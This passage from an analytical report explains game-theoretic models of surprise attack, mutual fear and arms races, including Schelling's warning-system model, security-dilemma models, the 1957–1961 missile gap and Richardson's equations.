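Even when the rates settle, they are too high, because each state ignores the danger that its own false alarms create for its rival. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Schelling calculated that two identical states that had to use identical warning systems would do best to agree to have none, provided that a successful surprise attack was worth less than peace. This conclusion differed sharply from the prevailing view at the RAND Corporation, which published the paper.

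An agreement merely to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a commander will wait for better evidence in an emergency. A state might not discover that its rival had cheated until the rival attacked.

### The second padlock

Neither side can see how the other will interpret a warning, so Schelling looked for things that both can observe. The most unexpected was a state's own ability to launch a surprise attack, because the state may be better off without it.

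In one of his examples, *h* is again 0.5, and *P* is 0.2 for one state and 0.6 for its rival. The more reliable state gets 0.12 from mutual restraint and 0.2 from attacking a rival that has chosen restraint, so it attacks. Its rival foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the reliable state is visibly unable to surprise anyone, it gains nothing from attacking first. It then holds back, because restraint gives it 0.08 rather than 0. Its rival no longer has to expect an attack and gets 0.56, so the reliable state's loss of a military advantage makes both states better off.

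Schelling compared this to two business partners who do not quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a rich state might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

The argument applies even if a victory by surprise is worth more than peace, as long as surprise is unreliable. Let *Q* be the chance that a surprise attack works, the same for both sides. The limit becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. If victory is worth 1.5 (*h* = 1.5) and surprise always works, both sides attack. If surprise works half the time, both sides hold back as long as *P* is below 0.25.

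Hiding or hardening the weapons needed for retaliation lowers *Q*, so restraint remains possible at a higher *P*. Later in 1958, Schelling argued that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people, which was nearly the opposite of what most people meant by disarmament. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) reported a widespread change in thinking about arms control over the previous year or so, much of it due to the new attention to surprise attack.

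This reasoning led Schelling to think that the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, while Americans hoped the search would never succeed. He also compared mutual vulnerability to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side now held the other's population hostage without moving anyone.

Schelling came to doubt that fewer weapons always meant more safety after a calculation about missile numbers. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than that. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. A treaty that allowed both sides large arsenals would therefore be harder to cheat on than one that allowed small ones.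 Schelling called the example "much too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races". It also assumes that each missile can destroy only one other, which is no longer true when a missile carries several accurate warheads.

### Where stability came from

Benjamin Wilson thinks Schelling took his idea of stability from economics. In his view, strategists and historians were wrong to assume for so long that game theory, or simply the logic of rational deterrence, implied that protected weapons would make the nuclear balance stable.

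Schelling had trained as a Keynesian macroeconomist in the 1940s, and he published a textbook on national income in 1951. In a standard Keynesian model, an increase in spending raises incomes. People spend part of the extra income, which raises incomes again by a smaller amount, and so on until the economy settles at a new level. The warning-system model works in much the same way, with false alarms in place of income, and Schelling used the economists' word "multiplier". Each state reacts to its rival's current behaviour instead of predicting what the rival will do. Such prediction defines a problem in game theory, so Schelling had largely left game theory behind by this point in the paper.

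Wilson is persuasive about where the model came from, but that doesn't show game theory couldn't have produced the same result. Schelling also considered two states that know how each other's warning systems work but cannot see the settings, so each must reason about what the other will choose. He found an equilibrium at exactly the settings where the step-by-step process settled. And the case for protecting retaliatory forces requires only the limit *P* < 1 − *h*, which comes from the original game.

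That limit does not guarantee peace, however, because it relies on Schelling's assumption that both players will choose restraint when they can see it is best for both. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, goes further, arguing that the usual behavioural assumptions of game theory, applied consistently, do not produce stable deterrence. In his view, Schelling's main insights depended on recognising the theory's limits. The claim that game theory implies stability is therefore too strong, even for the game people most often have in mind when they make it.

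The word "stable" also had several meanings. In the warning-system model, it means that false-alarm rates stop rising, even if they stop at a dangerous level. Strategists soon used it for a situation in which neither side wants to strike first. In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin had described a "truly stable state" as one in which one's own cities and nuclear forces were safe from attack and the enemy's were not.

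The policy of protecting America's power to strike back was older than Schelling's theory. Albert Wohlstetter and two colleagues at RAND had written a study on it in 1956, two years before Schelling's paper. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson said strategists often used stability to justify policies they already preferred for other reasons. Many of them represented weapons contractors and other institutions that wanted more military research. They rejected disarmament partly because whichever side rearmed first would have a large advantage. Wilson calls this argument convenient for the organisations they worked for.

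Schelling's argument may have been right even though it was convenient. His missile arithmetic doesn't depend on who funded it, and a few hidden weapons would matter a great deal if arsenals were very small. Wilson's history is better evidence of why Washington found these arguments attractive than of whether they were sound.

A more damaging problem, which Gavin (2026) raises in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, is that few modern wars seem to have started the way Schelling feared. Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it came after months of American demands that both governments knew were likely to lead to war. Gavin also points out that Schelling did not always want a calmer nuclear balance. In 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that, if fighting broke out over Berlin, the United States should use nuclear weapons to raise the risk of a wider war until the Soviets backed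 down.

Schelling's game leaves out disputes like the one over Berlin. It takes as given the value of peace, the value of surprise and a known chance of attack, all of which politics can change. Gavin notes that the superpowers reached a rough understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States still had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. Their relations got worse in the 1970s, after they signed treaties meant to preserve mutual vulnerability. He argues that political interests influenced the relationship far more than the balance of weapons did, but he does not claim that the treaties caused the decline.

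## Later models: doubtful motives and misread moves

Schelling assumed that both players know how likely an unintended attack is. Real governments rarely do, and later game theorists have studied leaders who are unsure what a rival wants or may misread what it has done. Either problem can lead two governments into a conflict that neither wanted, even if aggressors are rare.

### How a few aggressors frighten everyone else

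In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two leaders decide simultaneously whether to attack, which can also stand for entering disputed territory or buying new weapons. If both hold back, both get 0. Each leader has their own cost of attacking, known only to them, and every cost from 0 up to a maximum *c* is equally likely. A leader who attacks a rival who holds back gains *a*, while a leader who holds back and is attacked loses *d*, which is larger than *a*.

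A leader who thinks the rival will attack with probability *p* does better to attack if their own cost is below

*a* + *p*(*d* − *a*).

Suppose *a* is 0.1, *d* is 1 and *c* is 1.2. If nobody expected an attack, only leaders with costs below 0.1 would attack. These true aggressors, about 8 percent of leaders, would attack even a rival they knew to be peaceful. Every leader knows that the rival has an 8 percent chance of being one, which raises the cutoff to 0.175. Leaders with costs between 0.1 and 0.175 now attack as well, though they would have left a trusted rival alone. The chance of an attack is now 15 percent, which raises the cutoff to 0.23 and the chance to 19 percent, and so on. The process stops at a cutoff of 0.4, where 33 percent of leaders attack, three quarters of them only because they are afraid.

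It stops there because about 17 percent of leaders, those with costs above *d*, would rather suffer an attack than launch one. In this model, the share of leaders who attack equals the number of true aggressors divided by the number of leaders whose minds are already made up, which here is 8 out of 25.

If *c* is below *d*, every leader would strike first if sure an attack was coming, and everyone attacks, however rare true aggressors are. For example, with *d* at 1, *a* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.99, about 1 percent of leaders are true aggressors and the other 99 percent attack out of fear.

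Voters can make the fear worse in an extension of the model that Baliga and Sjöström wrote with David Lucca, in which leaders want to stay in office. A leader who needs the support of the typical citizen, who is neither an aggressor nor a pacifist, has to match whatever the rival does. Two such leaders tend to keep the peace, but if the world looks hostile, each becomes more aggressive than a dictator would. The most dangerous leader in this model can survive starting an unnecessary fight but would lose power if a rival attacked while the country was unready.

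### When talk helps

Cheap talk means messages that require no sacrifice to send and commit nobody to anything. It often deserves little trust. Every leader in the model wants the rival to hold back, so each seems to have a reason to sound peaceful. In a 1907 interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese, which made relations with Britain worse.

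Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this problem. Before acting, each leader says either "Hawk" or "Dove". True aggressors, and some others with low costs, say "Dove" because they hope to catch the rival unready. The most peaceful leaders also say "Dove". The leaders in between say "Hawk" because they most want to know what the rival will do.

If both say "Hawk", neither attacks, since a true aggressor would have pretended to be peaceful. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both attack. If both say "Dove", the peaceful leaders hold back and the aggressors attack. Peaceful leaders can accept that risk because the leaders in between, whose fear would have spread to them, have identified themselves by saying "Hawk".

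Talk can make peace much more likely, but it makes peace almost certain only when true aggressors are much rarer than one in a hundred. If *d* is 1 and *c* is 0.9, everyone attacks when there is no talk. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give about an 82 percent chance of peace if one leader in 900 is a true aggressor, and 58 percent if one in 90 is. If one in nine is, this kind of talk cannot work.

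An outsider's statements can also do harm. Suppose an extremist in country A wants A's leader to attack and knows the leader's real attitude, which country B does not. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when A's leader is wavering. The statement makes B more likely to attack, and A's leader, knowing this, attacks too. B cannot safely ignore the statement, because A expects B to react. The extremist's silence is also alarming, since it may mean that A's leader needs no encouragement. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a provocation is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

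Talk helps less when the doubt is about weapons. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied two states that are unsure whether offence or defence has the advantage. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if offence does and a stag hunt if defence does. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the balance. A state that reads defence as barely ahead has to consider that its rival may read offence as ahead and attack. That risk makes attacking its own best choice too. A state with a slightly more reassuring reading then faces the same problem, and so on through every possible reading.

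Acharya and Ramsay proved that if restraint requires more than 50 percent confidence in the rival, both states always attack, however accurate their readings are. The stag hunt in this report's first section meets that condition because restraint there requires two-thirds confidence. In many versions of Acharya and Ramsay's game, letting the states talk first made no difference.

The proof relies on states that may be certain that defence has the advantage and that the rival knows this, yet still have doubts, several layers further up, about what the rival thinks they think. No cabinet reasons like that, and Acharya and Ramsay treat these layers as a metaphor for leaders' deeper suspicions. Their result is a reason to doubt that talk will usually work, but it is weak evidence about how often real states fail to escape the security dilemma.

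### One misread move

Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow only two kinds of state: a normal one, which prefers peace, and a bad one, which always attacks. Mutual peace is worth 1 to a normal state and mutual conflict is worth 0. Attacking a rival that holds back is worth *g*, which is less than 1, and suffering such an attack costs *l*. Suppose a normal state thinks its rival is bad with probability *m*, and expects a normal rival to hold back. Restraint is at least as good as attacking when

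(1 − *m*) − *ml* ≥ (1 − *m*)*g*,

which is the same as

*m* ≤ 1/(1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)).

When *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1, half their values in the earlier stag hunt, the limit is one third. If *l* rises to 4, the limit falls to one ninth. When *l* equals *g*, the limit is the same as Schelling's 1 − *h*. Each state's suspicion of the other has to be below the limit. If everyone knows that A is peaceful but A is too suspicious of B, A will attack, and B will attack because it expects A to.

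Schelling treated the chance of attack as fixed, but suspicion can change with evidence. Suppose A moves first and B responds to what it sees. B always recognises a hostile move but misreads a peaceful one 10 percent of the time. B initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is bad. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would be bad, and all of them would look hostile. The other 900 would be peaceful, but B would misread 90 of them. Of the 190 that looked hostile, 100 would be bad, so one hostile-looking move raises B's suspicion from 10 to 53 percent. That is well over the one-third limit, so B retaliates, even in the 90 cases where A did nothing wrong.

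B has reasoned correctly. The same observation would raise its suspicion to 92 percent if it misread 1 percent of peaceful moves, but to only 27 percent if it misread 30 percent, in which case it would hold back. A government that knows its intelligence is poor has some reason to ignore an alarming report.

### Conflicts that do not end

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the two states play repeatedly and take turns moving first. Suppose both are peaceful, each starts with 10 percent suspicion, and the misreading rate is 5 percent. A makes a peaceful move, but B misreads it as hostile. B's suspicion rises to 69 percent, so B makes a hostile move on its own turn.

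A does not know about the misreading. It sees three possible explanations: B is bad, B misread A's last move, or A has just misread B's. Its suspicion rises to 53 percent. With these payoffs, A would risk a peaceful move only if its suspicion were below about 47 percent, so it turns hostile too. B expected a hostile reply to its own hostile move whatever A's motives were, so it learns nothing from A's reply, and neither state ever tries peace again.

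If A could see that B had misread its move, A would excuse B's response and keep making peaceful moves until B read one correctly, and the conflict would end. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that two peaceful states eventually settle into peace if each can see the other's misreadings. Conflict can be permanent only if one side does not know what the other thinks it saw, which they call a misunderstanding.

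They see something like this in the dispute over Taiwan. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a serious escalation. At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister each said their own side's policy had not changed and the other's had. But China also has ambitions regarding Taiwan, which better mutual understanding would not remove.

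The conflict is not always permanent. If the misreading rate is 10 percent instead of 5, B's hostile move raises A's suspicion only to 37 percent, because an innocent explanation is more likely. A will then try peace again. In this model, more accurate intelligence can therefore turn a temporary conflict into a permanent one.

That result depends on players caring only about the current round. A more patient government might accept some danger now to find out whether its rival is peaceful, which is the idea behind costly reassurance. The model also makes peaceful moves unusually convincing, because bad states never pretend to be peaceful. If they sometimes did, peace would be harder to restore.

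### How many conflicts are tragic?

Andrew Kydd found that tragic spirals between two states seeking only security should be a small share of conflicts. This makes sense in a single round, because a bad state causes conflict with everyone it meets, while two peaceful states fight only after a misreading. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's one-round game, if each state sees a 10 percent chance that the other is bad and the misreading rate is 10 percent, about 30 percent of conflicts are between two peaceful states. If the misreading rate falls to 1 percent, their share falls to 4 percent. Kydd's model is somewhat different, but he also found that better information reduces the share of tragic conflicts.

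Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold over many rounds. In their model, two groups each remember only the other's latest move. One misreading starts a conflict, and later generations inherit it without knowing why it began. After enough time, though, they realise they can infer little about the other side from an old conflict, since a misreading would probably have started one by then anyway. So they try peace again, and it lasts until the next misreading.

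The table shows what happens with the same payoffs and 10 percent initial suspicion, when both groups are in fact peaceful.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Rounds from one fresh attempt at peace to the next | Share of rounds with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 10% |
| 1% | 12 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 6% |

When groups misread each other's moves less often, fewer conflicts start, but each one lasts longer because a move that looks hostile is stronger evidence of bad intentions. With a misreading rate of 0.1 percent, conflicts between peaceful groups make up about 20 percent of all conflict in this version, compared with 0.4 percent in the one-round game. Conflict would disappear only if the groups started with less suspicion and also made fewer mistakes.

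Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which broke out repeatedly from 1851 to 1902 and again in the 1940s. Hard-line leaders arranged the power-sharing agreement that the parties signed in 1957, so peace did not come because either side had softened its aims. But the fighting in the 1940s began partly because the Conservatives feared permanent exclusion from power, and the model does not include fears about the future balance of power.

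The assumption that each side remembers only one move is also extreme for governments, which have archives and diplomats. It fits better where the two sides disagree about the past. Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, said of such conflicts that "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

Kydd's result therefore does not show that tragic conflicts are rare in long rivalries. But even in the repeated game with these numbers, most conflicts involve at least one real aggressor. In his 2005 book on trust, Kydd sided with historians who blame the Cold War more on Soviet expansionism than on mutual fear.

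### When fear keeps the peace

In all these models, a leader who expects an attack becomes more likely to attack. The opposite can be true, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants to stay on course if the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who thinks the other is reckless has more reason to swerve.

Baliga and Sjöström's first model becomes a game of this kind if the values of *a* and *d* are swapped, so that a successful attack gains 1 and giving way loses only 0.1. With *c* still at 1.2, about 8 percent of leaders attack no matter what and 17 percent never do, as before. The rest attack only if they think the rival will give way. If nobody feared an attack, 83 percent of leaders would attack. Fear reduces that to 48 percent, whereas in the original version it raised the figure from 8 to 33 percent.

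Whether a standoff between two governments resembles chicken or a stag hunt depends partly on their weapons. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two states that can each challenge the other's hold on disputed territory. If war would do great damage, the game resembles chicken. If war would do little damage and moving first gives a large advantage, it resembles a stag hunt. Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive, and moving first gives little advantage if both sides have second-strike capability, so a nuclear standoff should usually be closer to chicken.

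But in their model, when the cost of war rises from a low level, challenges become more common at first, because each side expects the other to concede more. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev replied, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

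If fear restrains a rival, a government may not want to remove all of that rival's doubts. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a weak state that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction. It faces a strong state that could be either greedy or fearful. A greedy state would attack if the weak state were unarmed, and a fearful one would attack if it were armed. The weak state may be safest if it keeps its rival uncertain, because a moderate chance that it has the weapons could deter a greedy rival without provoking a fearful one. If inspections revealed the truth, one of the two types would attack.

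Saddam Hussein may have been trying something like this in the late 1990s, when Iraq no longer had such weapons but did not prove it. The United States invaded in 2003 with the stated purpose of disarming Iraq. The strategy works only if the chance that a country has the weapons is high enough to deter a greedy rival but low enough not to provoke a fearful one, and a government has no reliable way to know whether it is.

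### Bad faith

The leaders in these models draw reasonable conclusions from the evidence they have. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that an arms build-up can still make a rival more afraid, even without psychological bias. Such bias can add to the damage. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their aims are compatible, because policymakers misjudge each other's motives.

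Jervis put much more weight on psychology than the game theorists do. He argued that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe, so two governments can watch the same event and grow more confident in opposite conclusions. They can therefore misunderstand each other even when both have seen every move correctly.

A state can discover that some of its beliefs are false by acting on them. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a state that bullies a rival because it thinks the rival is cowardly. If the rival resists, the state learns that it was wrong. A belief that the rival is acting in bad faith is harder to disprove, because both friendly and hostile behaviour can seem to fit it.

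Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied how John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, interpreted Soviet behavior. Holsti started from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may not match reality. When Dulles thought the Soviets were becoming less hostile, he put it down to weakness or failure, and his low opinion of the Soviet government did not improve. He took hostile acts as confirmation of that opinion and concessions as a sign that pressure was working and should continue.

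Dulles's reasoning made some sense. An aggressor in trouble might well make concessions, and if Dulles thought it was as likely to make them as a peaceful government, he could learn nothing from them about Soviet intentions. The mistake would be to treat every concession this way, including those that a merely weakened aggressor would have been unlikely to make. Holsti also relied largely on public statements, which Dulles had political reasons to keep tough.

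American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew* reports that critics also thought anticommunism had blinded Dulles to Soviet change, while colleagues admired his almost complete command of the facts. If both groups were right, better information would not have helped him much.

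## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s the CIA, run by John Foster Dulles's brother Allen, had to estimate how many nuclear missiles the Soviets could fire at the United States. Its analysts could not find any missiles outside the test range, but they forecast hundreds. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", with the Soviets ahead, which Dr. Strangelove parodies in General Turgidson's "mineshaft gap". By late 1961 the analysts knew that the United States was well ahead.

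### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October the Soviets used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower told reporters that he was not concerned. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* says that the press and the public did not believe him, although the launch had not surprised his government.

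In November a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret study, later known as the Gaither report after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither. Robert Sprague, who argued with General LeMay about striking first, had replaced him as director. The panel worried most about American bombers on unprotected airfields. It thought a surprise attack in a quiet period could destroy most of them, and that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to do it with missiles. It wanted bombers that could take off within 7 to 22 minutes, fallout shelters for the whole country, and a first force of 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80. The full programme would cost $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. The report's text is in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

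The panel said it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", but a frightened state would have been arming too. The panel noted in its timetable that Soviet bombers were just as exposed to a surprise attack as American ones, and 600 American missiles would have exposed them further. It expected "no end to the technical moves and counter-moves", and it urged continued attempts to limit arms by agreement. Eisenhower accepted little of the programme beyond a slight increase in spending.

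### Counting missiles that nobody could find

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to make the fear worse. In November 1957 he challenged the Americans to a "peaceful rocket contest", as Time's *Shooting Match* reported, and in February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. According to the CIA (1959), a Soviet delegate to a conference on preventing surprise attack told Americans over dinner that the Soviets already had operational ICBM bases "in more than token number".

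Unlike the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove*, who keep a finished weapon secret, Khrushchev announced weapons he had not built. CIA analysts accepted his claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles, and they had some reason to, because earlier Soviet announcements about missile tests had usually been true.

Two months after Sputnik, the intelligence agencies forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviets would have their first ten ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest and 500 two or three years later. Later forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table gives numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret history written for the CIA.

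| | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| **Mid-1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| **Mid-1962** | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| **Mid-1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The disagreement was widest in August 1960, when the CIA's director forecast 400 launchers for mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

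The analysts had monitored the missile's tests and knew that it worked, but they knew almost nothing about where the Soviets were deploying it. In early 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range. Analysts also estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, and they saw no sign of construction on that scale. But American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

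The Air Force concluded that the missiles were there and the planes had missed them. The Army's intelligence chief thought that finding no missiles was important evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that most of the other agencies tried to work out what the Soviets would want. For example, they calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy the American bomber bases, but admitted the answer varied too much to be reliable.

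The Army had the better argument. An analyst might think a large Soviet programme is as likely as a tiny one, and that the cameras have an even chance of missing a large one. If the cameras then find nothing, the analyst should lower the chance of a large programme from 50 percent to 33 percent. The CIA's analysts were right that they had not proved there were no missiles, but the empty sites should have lowered their forecasts more than they did. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, would have preferred to give no numbers, but he wrote in a February 1961 note that the threat was too serious to leave them out (in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970).

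The Soviet Union had few ICBMs because its first model was a poor weapon. The missile was excellent for launching satellites, but it was enormous and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

### Corona and the announcement of superiority

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, replaced them. It produced its first usable pictures that August and photographed an ICBM site in December. By the summer of 1961 better pictures had revealed more sites and shown that many suspected ones were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, also said that the missile gap was a hoax, although he warned that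 the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the Air Force still believed there were about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even the lower estimate was too high. But the agencies' new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, was correct. They had also been roughly right about shorter-range missiles, for which the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe.

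Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, told reporters early in 1961 that he could find no gap in the Soviets' favour. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the broadcaster WGBH that this embarrassed the White House. Kennedy had used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

Gilpatric made the formal announcement on 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In the speech, which Time printed as *Our Real Strength*, he said American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he said he had wanted to deter Moscow over Berlin and persuade allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces.

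The speech alarmed Moscow because it implied that the Americans knew how few ICBMs the Soviets had, and perhaps where they were, even though a secure American second strike should have made a crisis calmer. Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a party congress, "The threat does not frighten us!", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

Khrushchev had been frightened for some time. In memoirs excerpted by Time, he recalls worrying that an enemy could spot his missiles on their open launch pads and destroy them. He suggested putting them in underground shafts, but his engineers said it would not work. When his son Sergei read that the Americans were building such silos, Khrushchev ordered his own. This Soviet reaction to American weapons made both countries safer, but his decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 was far more dangerous.

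### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, had written down a mathematical theory of such reactions in the 1930s. Let *x* and *y* be the stocks of arms that two states hold. The rates at which the stocks change are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The coefficient *k* stands for fear, or how strongly the first state responds to its rival's stock. The coefficient *a* stands for cost, which restrains the state more as its own stock grows. The constant *g* stands for grievance, which leads the state to arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding terms for the other state, respectively.

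The race settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that cost outweighs fear. Suppose the two states are identical, with cost and grievance both equal to 1. Each stock stops changing when *kx* − *x* + 1 = 0, or *x* = 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, each stock settles at 2. If *k* is 0.9, each settles at 10, and if *k* is 1 or more, the stocks grow without limit. Schelling's false-alarm rates settle under the same kind of condition.

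A race close to the limit also takes longer to settle. If the rates are yearly, the distance to the resting level halves every 1.4 years when *k* is 0.5 and every seven years when it is 0.9. For a long time, people in the second race would struggle to tell it from one that will never stop.

Exaggerating a rival's arms has the same effect as fearing them more. If *k* is 0.5 but each side overestimates the other's arms by 80 percent, both behave as if *k* were 0.9. If only one side exaggerates, its arms settle at about 3.5 and its better-informed rival's at 2.7, both above the 2 that each would reach with accurate estimates. If one side permanently overestimated the other's arms fourfold, this race would become unstable. In February 1960 most of the American agencies were overestimating the next year's Soviet force by a factor of at least 35, but photographs from the Corona satellites allowed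 them to correct their estimates within two years.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but Eisenhower did stop to think when he turned down most of the Gaither programme. The model is also a limited guide to causes. If *k* stays at 0.5 but grievance rises from 1 to 5 on both sides, each side's arsenal again settles at 10. The size of an arsenal therefore cannot show whether a state built it out of fear or for some other reason, such as ambition or pressure from people who profit from weapons.

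### Was fear only the argument?

The Air Force, which operated the bombers and ICBMs, consistently gave the highest forecasts of the Soviet threat. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and judged that the footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. Politicians had their own reasons to be alarmed. When Allen Dulles presented lower numbers to the Senate in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson, who ran for president that year, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

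Self-interest explains only part of the mistake. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecasts were nearly as bad as the Air Force's. British analysts made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs from very similar evidence, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions were partly to blame. Contractors did not always push the forecasts up, either. A panel that advised the CIA in 1959, which included executives from missile and electronics companies, persuaded the agencies that the Soviets were not running a crash programme.

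Events after September 1961 are better evidence for the role of domestic politics. If the Americans were building missiles because they feared the Soviet ones, they should have cut back when analysts removed most of those from their estimates. Instead, Gilpatric announced in his speech that the United States would speed up deliveries of missile submarines and expand production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM. The magazine writer Gresham reports that General Power of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the United States eventually built about 1,000. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), Kennedy's staff thought 450 missiles would be enough, and McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could get past Congress.

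Fear still played some part in this, since the agencies expected the Soviets to want several hundred ICBMs within a few years. Members of Congress had also spent four years hearing about a missile gap and were unlikely to accept a small force. The United States probably started building so quickly because it feared Soviet missiles, but it didn't stop sooner largely because of domestic politics.

The Soviet build-up is harder to explain. Sergei Khrushchev, in the National Park Service's *Sergei Khrushchev*, says his father thought being able to destroy America once was enough. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964, and by October 1972 the Soviets had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). The United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank critical of the action-reaction theory, argues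 that American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint. But the Americans were starting to put several warheads on each missile, so Moscow had little reason to see them as restrained.

### Statistical studies of arms races

Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which the two sides had been in an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of states, so his figures are weaker evidence that arms races are dangerous than they appear. Paul Diehl (1983) counted differently and found that only a quarter of disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of his 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

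Later studies again found a link between arms races and war, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Susan Sample found that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate before the Second World War, but found little sign of this in the nuclear age. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) first identified arms races between long-standing rivals, then checked what followed, and found that both disputes and wars were more likely. Even this does not prove that the weapons caused the wars, because governments also arm when they expect to fight.

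The evidence that rivals respond to each other's military spending is mixed. Richardson's equations fitted the budgets of the two European alliances before 1914 almost perfectly, but he had only four yearly changes to fit. Cusack and Ward (1981) found little support for his model in American, Soviet and Chinese spending. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith later found a pattern like Richardson's between India and Pakistan, but not between Greece and Turkey.

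The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers from 1957 to 1961, but it did not keep doing so. Wohlstetter (1974) checked 51 American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers made after the missile gap had collapsed. The actual number was above the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and above the top of it in 42. These results contradict a popular account of the Cold War, in which the United States always overestimated Soviet plans, built too much in response, and so provoked the Soviets into building more.

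Spending figures can also leave out important reactions. Western analysts had to estimate Soviet military budgets, and a government can respond to a rival by changing its weapons instead of buying more of them. Khrushchev's silos were a direct response to American ones, but they would be hard to find in a table of annual spending.

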